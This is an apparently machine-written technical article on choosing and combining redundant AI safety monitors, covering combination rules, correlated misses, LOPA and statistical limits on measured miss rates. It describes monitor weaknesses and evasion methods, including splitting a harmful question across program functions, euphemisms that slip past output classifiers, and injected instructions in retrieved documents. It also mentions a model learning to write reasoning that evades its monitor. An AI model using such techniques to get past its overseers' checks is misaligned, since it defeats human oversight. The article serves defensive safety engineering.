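# Choosing redundant safety monitors for AI systems when their reliability is poorly measured

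## What redundant safety layers do and how their verdicts combine

A safety layer is any check around an AI system that can stop, flag or escalate a harmful input, output or action. Developers deploy redundant layers, meaning several that overlap, so that one catches what another misses. The layers and the rule that combines their verdicts into a single decision form a stack. A chatbot's stack, for example, might include a keyword filter on the user's message, a second model that reads each reply before the user sees it, and a person who examines whatever the second model flags.

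Large developers now commonly layer their safeguards. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes the major labs and academic researchers converging on safeguards spread across the model, the application and the monitoring around it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, automatic classifiers and detection after the fact for the first model that the company rated at its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

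Choosing how many layers to use, and of which kinds, is a version of the redundancy allocation problem, which reliability engineers have studied since the 1960s. The problem is to decide how many spare components to build into a system, and of which type, when each spare adds cost, weight or volume. *A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* (2020) gives its two classic forms, which are to maximise reliability within fixed resources or to minimise cost while reaching a required reliability. Safety monitors can also flag harmless cases, which spare parts such as pumps mostly don't do, so each extra monitor may interrupt work as well as add expense.

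### What each kind of layer reads

Most layers are monitors, which read part of what passes through the system and return a verdict or a score. The part a monitor reads limits which harms it can detect.

Pattern rules, the simplest kind of layer, compare text or files with a fixed list of banned phrases, known attack strings or known illegal images. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes short Python filters that reject requests with characteristic attack patterns before the model receives them. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, used alongside automatic classifiers and human review. These rules are predictable and take little computing power, but a small change of wording can get past them.

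Text classifiers are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. An input classifier reads the user's message, and an output classifier reads the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got around both kinds at Anthropic. Some scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, so that no single piece looked harmful, and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the message that prompted it.

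An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations rather than on text. Activations are the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes each word. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe adds very little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. Google has put such probes into its Gemini products. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends combining probes with input and output filters, and argues that probes can be harder to evade because they follow the model's own processing of a request.

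That argument is plausible, though probes are not reliably the stronger layer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests and tuned every monitor to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts. The protected model refused 344 of the requests when they were blunt but answered them in softer wording. Two probes missed 270 and 259 of those 344, which was worse than three of the four text classifiers. The test did not include deliberate attacks on the probes, so it doesn't show how probes and classifiers compare under attack.

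Judge models are general-purpose language models given content and instructions for assessing it. They can apply a written policy and follow context that a small classifier would miss, but they cost much more per case. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safety report for an assistant that browses the web and uses other tools, describes a reasoning model that sorts content into categories of biological risk to determine whether the user may see it. For systems that act on their own, monitors can also read the model's written reasoning and its actions, as OpenAI does with Astra.

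Human review usually comes last. Reviewers read a small share of the traffic, mostly what automatic layers have escalated. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI uses reviewers with expertise in biological threats to help find and ban users who misuse the system. A ban can prevent a user's next attempt, but it can't withhold a reply the user has already read. A reviewer who must approve an action before it happens can block it, so prior approval is a different kind of layer, even if the same person does both jobs.

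The model's trained refusals are also a safety layer, since they stop some harmful requests. They are not monitors, because they do not return a separate verdict that a developer could combine with others.

### Miss rates and false-alarm rates

A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to flag. Research papers more often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. OpenAI reports a recall of 0.838 for its reasoning monitor on a deliberately difficult test set, so the monitor missed 16.2% of the harmful cases there.

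The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a layer flags, while precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The same monitor had a precision of 0.647, meaning about 35% of its flags fell on content that should have passed. Precision depends heavily on the proportion of harmful cases in the test set, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from it without knowing that proportion.

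Both rates depend on the layer and on the cases it is tested on. Karne found that Llama Guard 3, a text classifier from Meta, flagged 94% of blunt requests and 15% of indirect requests for the same things, using the same threshold. Its miss rate was therefore 6% on the blunt version and 85% on the indirect one.

They also depend on the threshold, the score above which a monitor flags a case. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. To compare monitors fairly, researchers often fix the false-alarm rate and then measure misses, as Karne did at 1%. Products may need a far lower rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which is close to a false-alarm rate because nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless.

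The joint miss rate of a set of layers is the share of harmful cases that every layer misses. It depends on how much the layers' misses overlap, as well as on their individual miss rates. Suppose two layers each miss 10 of the same 100 harmful cases. Their joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0%, if they miss entirely different cases, to 10%, if they miss the same ones.

### Three rules for combining verdicts

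When several layers judge the same case, the stack needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. The stack acts if at least one layer flags under the any-flag rule, and only if every layer flags under the all-must-flag rule. Both are cases of the k-of-n rule, in which the stack acts if at least k of its n layers flag, with k = 1 for any-flag and k = n for all-must-flag. Engineers use a two-of-three rule in some aircraft controls, so that two working computers can outvote a faulty one.

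As an example, we assume that three layers each have a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and that their errors are independent, meaning that one layer erring on a case doesn't change the probability that another will.

Under the any-flag rule, a harmful case gets through only if all three layers miss it, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. A harmless case passes only if no layer flags it, which happens with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9703, so the false-alarm rate is 2.97%.

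Under a two-of-three rule, a harmful case gets through if at least two layers miss it. There are three ways for exactly two to miss, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and one way for all three to miss, with probability 0.001. The total is 0.028, or 2.8%. The same calculation using each layer's false-alarm rate, 0.01, gives a combined false-alarm rate of about 0.03%.

Under all-must-flag, the stack catches a harmful case only if all three layers flag it. This happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the stack misses 27.1% of harmful cases.

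| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Missed per 1,000 harmful cases | Flagged per million harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 10% | 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| Any-flag | 0.1% | 2.97% | 1 | 29,701 |
| Two-of-three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 28 | 298 |
| All-must-flag | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 271 | 1 |

Two-of-three misses less and raises fewer false alarms than a single layer. Any-flag misses far less but nearly triples the false alarms, and all-must-flag misses more than a single layer. This does not yet settle which rule is best, because a developer can also change the thresholds, and a fair comparison would set them so that every stack has the same false-alarm rate.

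*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) states the general principle that any-flag helps when monitors miss different cases, and all-must-flag helps when they raise false alarms on different cases. Its experiment is a weak test of this principle. It paired a monitor built on a model's internal features with a hand-written sentence parser, on a simple grammar task. Requiring both to flag removed every false alarm without adding a miss. But the parser raised no false alarms by itself, and if the pair missed nothing, the parser can't have missed anything either, so it would have done just as well alone.

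All-must-flag is built into many cascades, even though it may seem a poor choice for safety, because a layer that is cheap to run passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. In ChatGPT agent, a fast classifier sends only the content it flags as biology-related to the reasoning monitor, so a block needs a flag from both. The fast classifier's recall was 0.960. If that figure and the reasoning monitor's recall of 0.838 applied to the same content and the misses were independent, one pass through the pair would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, and miss about 20%. This calculation illustrates the rule but does not estimate the system's performance, because OpenAI measured the two tiers on different test sets and the system checks a conversation at several points.

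### The multiplication argument and its assumption

The case for stacking safety layers rests largely on the miss rate under the any-flag rule. If layers have miss rates m₁, m₂, …, mₙ and their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is the product m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ. Reliability engineers use the same formula for components in parallel. *A Bi-Objective Markov Decision Process Design approach to redundancy allocation* (2025) describes a subsystem whose components are all active as failing only when all of them have failed.

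Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, multiply the miss rates of three layers protecting an insurance company's assistant, using rates they chose for illustration. The model refuses 60% of users' attempts to override the assistant's instructions, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% of attempts get past all three. False alarms also accumulate. Two classifiers with false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂ together block a share of harmless requests equal to 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂), which is 4.9% in their example.

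Their other cases show how much a layer's effect depends on what it checks. When the malicious instruction is in a document that the assistant retrieves, the input classifier rarely receives it, so adding that classifier lowers the attack's success rate only from 80% to 76%. When an employee retrieves a file without authorisation, the model and both classifiers together stop nothing, and only access control on the document helps. A layer that misses every case of some kind leaves the joint miss rate for that kind unchanged.

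The case for stacking safety layers is weakest in its assumption that the layers miss independently. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) observe that people who recommend stacking rarely explain their reasoning. They show that multiplying two layers' miss rates gives the exact rate at which both miss only when the misses are uncorrelated. Both they and Karne found that misses often overlap in practice.

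In the three-layer example, if all the layers missed exactly the same cases, the any-flag miss rate would be 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% found by multiplying their miss rates. Overlap among false alarms would help only modestly, lowering the false-alarm rate from 2.97% to 1% at best. A developer who wrongly assumes independence may therefore lose nearly all of the expected protection and still get most of the expected false alarms.

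### Chance and estimation uncertainty

Two kinds of doubt remain even when the layers are independent. One is chance. If a layer is known to miss exactly 10% of harmful cases, nobody can say whether it will miss the next one, but it will usually miss between about 80 and 120 out of 1,000. The calculations above already account for this chance variation.

Estimation uncertainty is doubt about the 10% figure itself. The figure comes from a test that may have included too few harmful cases to estimate the rate precisely, or cases unlike those the layer will process in use. Reliability engineers have the same difficulty with hardware. *Type-2 fuzzy reliability redundancy allocation problem and its solution* (2020) treats component reliabilities as uncertain partly because raw materials and manufacturers differ.

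An error in the layers' estimated miss rates affects some combination rules more than others. If each layer in the example really misses 20% of harmful cases, the any-flag miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.8%, eight times the forecast. The two-of-three rate rises from 2.8% to 10.4%, and the all-must-flag rate from 27.1% to 48.8%. Any-flag still misses the least, but its forecast was wrong by the largest factor, which matters a lot if the developer relied on that forecast to meet a safety target.

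An error in the estimated miss rate affects every case the stack screens, so it doesn't average out over many cases as chance tends to. Better testing can reduce this error, but no amount of testing would show in advance which individual cases a layer with a 10% miss rate will miss.

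## Setting the target and listing the candidate layers with their costs

To judge whether a stack's miss rate is low enough, a developer first has to decide how many harmful cases may get past it. That number sets the target miss rate. The developer can then list the layers that might meet the target, with what each would cost and what it shares with the others.

### From tolerable leaks to a required miss rate

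Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a month, 1 in 100,000 of them is harmful, and its developer will tolerate one leak a month, meaning one harmful request that the stack fails to stop. The service receives 100 harmful requests a month and one may get through, so the stack may miss 1%. In general:

required miss rate = tolerated leaks ÷ (requests × harmful share)

Under the any-flag rule, this is the joint miss rate that the layers must reach together.

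False alarms need a target too, because almost all of the 10 million requests are harmless. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms a month. A stack that met both targets would flag 99 harmful requests, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

One leak a month is an average. If leaks occur independently, a given month has about a 37% chance of no leaks and about a 26% chance of two or more. A developer who wants a 95% chance of no leaks in a given month must reduce the average to about 0.05 leaks a month. The stack may then miss only 0.05% of harmful requests, about one-twentieth of what an average of one leak a month allows.

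The harmful share is usually the least certain number in the formula, because developers mostly learn about the harmful requests that some layer caught. If the true share were 1 in 10,000, the service would receive 1,000 harmful requests a month and the stack could miss only 0.1% of them. Attackers can also retry. If a stack misses 1% of attempts, someone who tries 50 different wordings has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. For determined attackers, setting the target per attacker makes more sense than setting it per request, and so does counting bans among the defences.

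The tolerable number of leaks depends on the harm, so each kind of harm needs its own target. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most leaks would not lead to severe harm. If 1 in 100,000 did, one leak a month would mean roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of severe harm each year. The developer would still have to judge whether that risk is tolerable, and the 1 in 100,000 would probably be a guess.

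Trained refusals also count towards the target. If the model refuses 90 of the 100 harmful requests, the target allows the monitors to miss one of the remaining ten, or 10%. But they must achieve that rate on requests the model would answer, and Karne found that monitors mostly catch requests the model already refuses, so a 10% miss rate on a general set of harmful requests would not be enough evidence that the monitors meet the target.

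### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical plants and refineries have a standard method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), for working out how many safeguards they need to bring a risk down to a tolerable level. *LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes it as a simplified method that uses order-of-magnitude estimates, such as 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. Analysts apply it to one pair of cause and consequence at a time, such as a pump failure that leads to a toxic release.

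For each pair, the analysts estimate how often the cause occurs and how likely each layer is to fail when needed. This likelihood is called the layer's probability of failure on demand, and it corresponds to a monitor's miss rate. Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis* also gives its inverse, the risk reduction factor, which is 100 for a layer that fails 1 time in 100. If all these events are independent, multiplying the cause's frequency by every layer's failure probability gives the expected frequency of the accident.

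Slides from Purdue University give one failure in ten years as a typical frequency for a pump. If the company will tolerate the resulting accident once in 10,000 years, the layers must reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. Three layers that each fail 1 time in 10 would do this, as would one that fails 1 time in 10 and another that fails 1 time in 100. If the existing layers reduce the risk by only a factor of 100, the plant needs another layer or a better one.

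The answer depends heavily on which safeguards the analysts count. Under the Purdue rules, a safeguard counts as an independent protection layer only if it is designed to prevent the hazard in question, is independent of the cause and the other layers, reduces the risk at least tenfold, and can be audited. GE's *LOPA Workflow*, a software manual, attributes much the same requirements to IEC 61511, an international safety standard. Primatech warns that analysts often make mistakes at this step, and that a safeguard may count for one hazard but not for another.

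### What carries over to AI monitors

In LOPA, analysts judge each layer separately for each scenario, which suits AI monitors well. To reduce risk tenfold, a monitor must miss no more than 10% of the harmful cases in that scenario. In Karne's test, Llama Guard 3 would have met this limit on blunt requests but far exceeded it on indirect ones. The 1% target in the example requires a risk reduction factor of 100, so two layers that each miss 10% would meet it if their misses were independent.

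Independence from the cause is much harder to achieve. In a chemical plant, a worn pump seal has no effect on a relief valve elsewhere. With a chatbot, the cause may be a prompt that an attacker can design to get past both the model's refusals and the monitor. A judge model that reads the prompt is exposed to any instructions the attacker puts there. Under a strict reading of the LOPA rules, many AI monitors would get no credit against attackers who can study them.

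The frequency estimates are weaker too. Plant engineers can draw on long experience with pumps, while the number of attacks on a chatbot may jump in a day if someone publishes a working technique.

The tenfold rule is also a poor way to choose between AI monitors. Suppose layer A misses 10 of 100 harmful cases. Layer B misses 30 but catches all 10 that A misses, so A and B together miss none. Layer C misses only 5, but A misses those too, so A and C together still miss 5. LOPA would reject B and accept C based on their individual miss rates, although B is the better addition to A. LOPA also has no term for false alarms. It is most useful early on, to check claims about single layers and make a first estimate of how many layers are needed to meet the target.

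LOPA also requires "management of change", which AIChE lists among the core attributes of protection layers and which means controlling modifications that could affect them. An activation probe is tied to one model, so a developer who updates that model has to test the probe again.

### Listing the candidates and what they share

Safeguard selection under OpenAI's framework starts much as it does in LOPA. Staff identify the ways a severe harm could happen in a planned deployment and the safeguards that would address each one. They then choose how to measure each safeguard's efficacy and set a threshold it must meet.

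Listing the possible routes to harm and then the measures that could block each one produces a wider list of layers than starting from monitors. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes methods that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, such as filtering its training data. OpenAI's framework includes limits on who may use a model and on what the model can reach. These measures may reduce the number of harmful cases the monitors have to catch, and some work even when every monitor fails.

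The developer should also record what each candidate layer depends on, because layers that share a part can fail together from a single cause, which is called a common-cause failure. The table below lists these dependencies for an imaginary chatbot.

| Candidate | Base model | Training data | Vendor | What it reads | Shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Model A | Developer's harmful-request set | Developer | Whole conversation | Main model server |
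| Keyword filter | None | None (staff write the list) | Developer | User's message | Gateway |
| Input classifier | Model B | Developer's harmful-request set | Developer | User's message | Gateway |
| Activation probe | Model A | Developer's harmful-request set | Developer | Model A's activations | Main model server |
| Judge model | Model C | Unknown | Outside company | Message and reply | Outside company's server |
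| Human review | None | Written policy and examples | Contractor | Cases the judge flags | Review queue |

The refusals, the input classifier and the probe were all trained on the same set of harmful requests, so all three may miss a type of attack that the set lacks. The keyword filter and the input classifier read only the user's message, so neither would catch a malicious instruction in a document the chatbot retrieves. Human reviewers see only what the judge flags, so they can correct its false alarms but can't catch its misses. Nobody at the developer knows what data the judge was trained on, so although it looks like the most separate layer, it's safer to treat its training data as shared with the other layers until the outside company answers.

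The training column should also note whether the protected model learned from the same signal that a monitor reads. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score the model in training. Otherwise the model might learn to write reasoning that gets past a monitor reading it.

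The developer needs to know what happens to shared infrastructure during an outage. If the gateway in the table passes traffic unchecked when its filters stop working, one fault removes two layers. OpenAI chose the opposite for Control Room, a system for halting research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research servers refuse every request for model output if Control Room becomes unavailable. This design prevents leaks during an outage but stops all the work that depends on it.

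A dependency table can't show how strongly two layers' misses are correlated. Layers that share no dependencies may still miss the same cases because those cases are hard to recognise, and layers built on the same model may differ more than expected in which cases they miss. The table mainly helps a developer decide which pairs to test first.

### Pricing the candidates

A useful cost model separates compute, delay, false alarms, human review and upkeep, because they scale differently. Compute depends on how many cases a layer processes, review depends on how many it flags, and much of the upkeep stays the same regardless of traffic.

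In this example, a probe checks all 10 million of the service's monthly requests and sends 2% to a judge model, which takes one second and costs $0.002 per case. We assume the probe and judge together meet both targets, a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, and staff time costs $40 an hour. The prices are invented for illustration.

The developer may also want the judge to read some of what the probe passes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI taking a random 5% of the activity that its probes pass and sending it for further review. In the example, a 5% sample adds 490,000 cases to the 200,000 that the probe escalates. The judge can read the sample afterwards without delaying anyone.

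| Cost | How to calculate it | Monthly amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cases read × price per case | $1,380 for the judge, plus a little for the probe |
| Delay | Requests held × seconds each | 56 hours of waiting across all users |
| False alarms | Harmless requests × false-alarm rate | About 10,000 interrupted requests |
| Human review | Flags × minutes per flag | 842 hours, or about $33,700 |
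| Upkeep | Hours of retesting and revision | 100 hours, or $4,000 |

Human review costs far more than compute here. Halving the false alarms would save nearly $17,000 a month. Removing the judge's random sample would save $980 and leave the developer knowing much less about what the probe misses. Running the judge on every request would cost $20,000 in compute and add almost 2,800 hours of waiting.

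Compute matters more when monitors follow long tasks in detail. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models. That estimate covers OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, so it is a poor guide to the overhead of monitoring a chatbot.

A slow response can also make a layer ineffective. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the flag is false before they are expected to pause the activity. Control Room needs up to 35 seconds to stop a job. If every step took its full time, the activity could continue for about an hour. A harm that takes five minutes should therefore count as a miss for this layer, even if the monitor flagged it correctly.

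### Keeping harm and cost apart

If the developer puts a price on each leak and chooses the stack with the lowest total cost, the choice may depend mostly on which estimate of the damage they use. Suppose one stack costs $50,000 a month and leaks one harmful case, while another costs $20,000 and leaks three. The cheaper stack has the lower total only if a leak costs less than $15,000. Estimates of the damage that range from $1,000 to $10 million could therefore support either stack.

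A single total also doesn't show who bears each burden. The developer pays for compute, harmless users put up with interruptions, and a leak may injure people who have never used the service. A stack could even have a lower total than the alternatives but fail the leak target, because savings on reviewers offset the extra leaks.

The developer still has to weigh money against harm eventually, and choosing between those two stacks implicitly puts a price on a leak. Keeping the figures separate until then lets the people responsible see that price before they accept it. They can first discard any stack that is worse than another on every measure, because that doesn't require pricing a leak.

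### What developers and public institutes require

The aviation and nuclear power industries usually use a document called a safety case to show that safeguards are adequate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AI developers have begun to adopt the idea, though with less precise standards.

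OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a Safeguards Report for models that reach "High" capability. The report lists the safeguards against each route to harm, describes how effective they are, assesses the remaining risk and notes any limitations in the evidence. An internal committee then recommends deployment, further testing or stronger safeguards. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that leaves a lot to the committee's judgement.

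OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extends the requirement to an earlier stage. It argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

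The Indian Express lists several of the recommended practices, including live monitoring with high recall, alerts that can pause a run automatically, repeated attacks by testers on the systems that contain the model, and records that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer can't use them as a checklist for a public chatbot. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted whether the guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be a large improvement. Raj reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

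The UK government's AI Security Institute has concentrated on misuse by people. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from obtaining harmful information or actions from a model. It introduces a paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, whose five principles form a step-by-step plan for evaluation. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example safety case to help developers turn test results into decisions. The guidance is still developing. In October 2026 the institute published the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need and said it would work with industry on them.

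OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses any set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how to enforce this.

Even if each safeguard meets its own threshold, the whole stack may not be good enough, because the layers may miss the same cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes judging whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage of development. For the service with a 1% target, that judgement would require testing all the layers on the same harmful cases, probably several hundred of them.

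## Estimating how often one layer misses

If a monitor flags all 300 harmful cases in a test, its measured miss rate is 0%, but its true miss rate may be higher. A monitor that misses 1 case in 200 would have about a 22% chance of flagging all 300. The developer can calculate how high the true miss rate could be before flagging all 300 cases would be surprising.

### Exact limits and the rule of three

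Statisticians usually call a result surprising if its probability is below 5%. If a layer's true miss rate is m and the test cases are independent, the probability of no misses in n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 cases, the limit is 0.99%. A layer with a higher miss rate would miss at least one case in more than 95% of tests of that size.

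The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation and puts the limit at about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had treated a series of more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests and finds that 299 clean cases are needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Lowering that to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases, and the 0.05% target from the earlier example, which gave a 95% chance of a month without leaks, would take about 6,000.

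If the layer misses some cases, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) limit is the miss rate at which there would be a 5% probability of seeing that many misses or fewer. Standard statistical software calculates it.

| Misses | Cases | Estimated miss rate | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 40 | 2.5% | 11.3% |
| 20 | 400 | 5% | 7.2% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 1.0% |
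| 0 | 3,000 | 0% | 0.1% |

The more familiar method, adding and subtracting about two standard errors, works badly here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that small test sets often produce perfect scores. The standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, which implies complete certainty. The paper recommends Wilson intervals, which use a better approximation, or Bayesian intervals.

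*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measured how often several kinds of interval contained the true rate. With 15 cases, Wilson intervals contained it 96% of the time, but intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data, did so only 69% of the time. On data from real evaluations, the bootstrap reached 86% at 15 cases and 95% at 100. Wilson intervals fell to 91% in their worst setting. The exact limit's coverage never falls below the stated 95%, so it is the safer choice for a safety claim, although the limit itself is often a little too high.

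### When the lower estimate has the higher limit

In the table, the layer that missed 1 case in 40 has a lower estimated miss rate than the layer that missed 20 in 400 (2.5% versus 5%), but its upper limit is higher (11% versus 7%). Judged by the upper limits, only the second layer would meet the 10% maximum from layer of protection analysis.

The first layer may still be the better one. If every miss rate was equally plausible before the tests, there is about a 62% chance that it misses less often. Its limit is high mostly because its test was short, and wrongly rejecting it would probably be worse than running it on another 360 cases.

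*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to using upper limits as estimates, arguing that they can backfire in later predictions and decisions and that "it is better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that multiplying limits compounds their pessimism. If two layers each flag all of their 300 cases, multiplying their 1% limits gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%. With the same even-handed starting beliefs and independent misses, a developer could be about 99% confident, rather than 95%, that the true joint rate is no higher than that. In practice, ignoring overlap between the layers' misses is likely to understate the joint rate by much more than multiplying the limits overstates it.

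An upper limit on a layer's miss rate is suitable for checking whether the layer meets a target, but comparing layers also requires each layer's estimated miss rate and the number of cases used to estimate it.

### Mislabelled test cases

The limits above assume that every case in the harmful test set is actually harmful. Suppose 3% of them are harmless and the layer rightly passes those. If the layer truly misses 1% of harmful cases, its measured miss rate will be:

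0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0397, or about 4%

Even a perfect layer would have a measured miss rate of 3%. A larger test doesn't lower this minimum, and only makes the developer more confident in the wrong estimate.

The floor also hides differences between good layers. A layer with a true miss rate of 0.1% would have a measured miss rate of 3.1% on this test, only slightly better than the 1% layer's, even though it misses a tenth as many harmful cases. A worse layer could score higher by flagging the mislabelled cases, because the test would count each of those false alarms as a catch.

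The easiest remedy is to reread the cases that the layer passed. The layer would pass about 40 cases in a test of 1,000, and about 30 of those would be labelling errors. Removing those 30 leaves about 10 misses in 970 cases, or 1%. Reviewers should not know which cases the layer passed, since they might excuse real misses. Mixing in some flagged cases would hide this from them, and would also reveal some of the false alarms that had counted as catches.

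### Requests that the model answers

Even with perfect labels, a test can mislead if it includes requests the model would refuse anyway. Karne therefore measured recall separately on requests that a model answered and requests it refused.

Karne sent each of the 647 requests eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Seven monitors then judged the same requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. The table gives the results for the version of the requests that the model answered most often. In that version, it answered 340 and refused 307.

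| Monitor | What it reads | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 0.70 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 0.91 |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 0.92 |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 0.96 |
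| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 0.86 |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Miss rates on the answered requests ranged from 45% to 96%.

The last column helps explain why this didn't show up in standard scores. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise far too many false alarms. The attention probe's AUROC of 0.92 means it ranked most harmful requests above most harmless prompts. But to be flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate, a request has to score higher than 99% of harmless prompts, and only 22% of the answered requests did.

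Overall recall also hides the gap because it combines requests the model refused with requests it answered. In the version that the model refused most often, it refused 635 of the 647 requests. Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of the whole set but only 6 of the 12 requests that the model answered. Twelve cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, and the two-sided 95% exact interval runs from 21% to 79%.

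The gap could arise because the model answers milder requests and the monitors catch more serious ones. To check this, Karne divided the requests into eight categories of harm. Averaged over the four text monitors, the ratio was above one in every category, so differences between categories don't account for the gap. The gap also remained when Karne loosened the threshold to let the text monitors flag 10% of harmless prompts. They still caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones, on average.

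gpt-oss-safeguard, the best monitor on this set, missed 153 (44%) of the 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another. Doubtful labels can't explain much of that. Two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 297 of the requests. Even if the other 47 were all harmless and had all been counted among the monitor's misses, it would have missed 106 of the 297, or 36%.

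The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. With a second model, Qwen3-32B, the text monitors' ratios ranged from 1.0 to 3.4, so the one with the lowest ratio showed almost no gap on the corresponding version of the requests. All the requests were single messages in English, and language models wrote most of the alternative wordings.

In practice, developers have few useful test cases. Gemma answered only 60 of the 647 requests in their original wording. Even if a monitor caught all 60, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 5%. If Gemma kept answering at the same rate, a developer would need about 3,200 harmful requests to collect 300 that it answered.

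Karne also retrained Qwen3Guard on matched sets of harmful and harmless requests, which raised its recall on answered requests from 24% to 89% in a separate test. The retrained monitor also flagged 9% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, up from 0.4%. With a different choice of training examples, recall fell to 4%. A miss rate measured before retraining is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate afterwards.

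### Why testing can't show very low rates

Software engineers reached the limits of this kind of testing decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

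Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli used a model fitted to one program's test record to predict when the program would become reliable enough. They found that it would need 23 fixes, and that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

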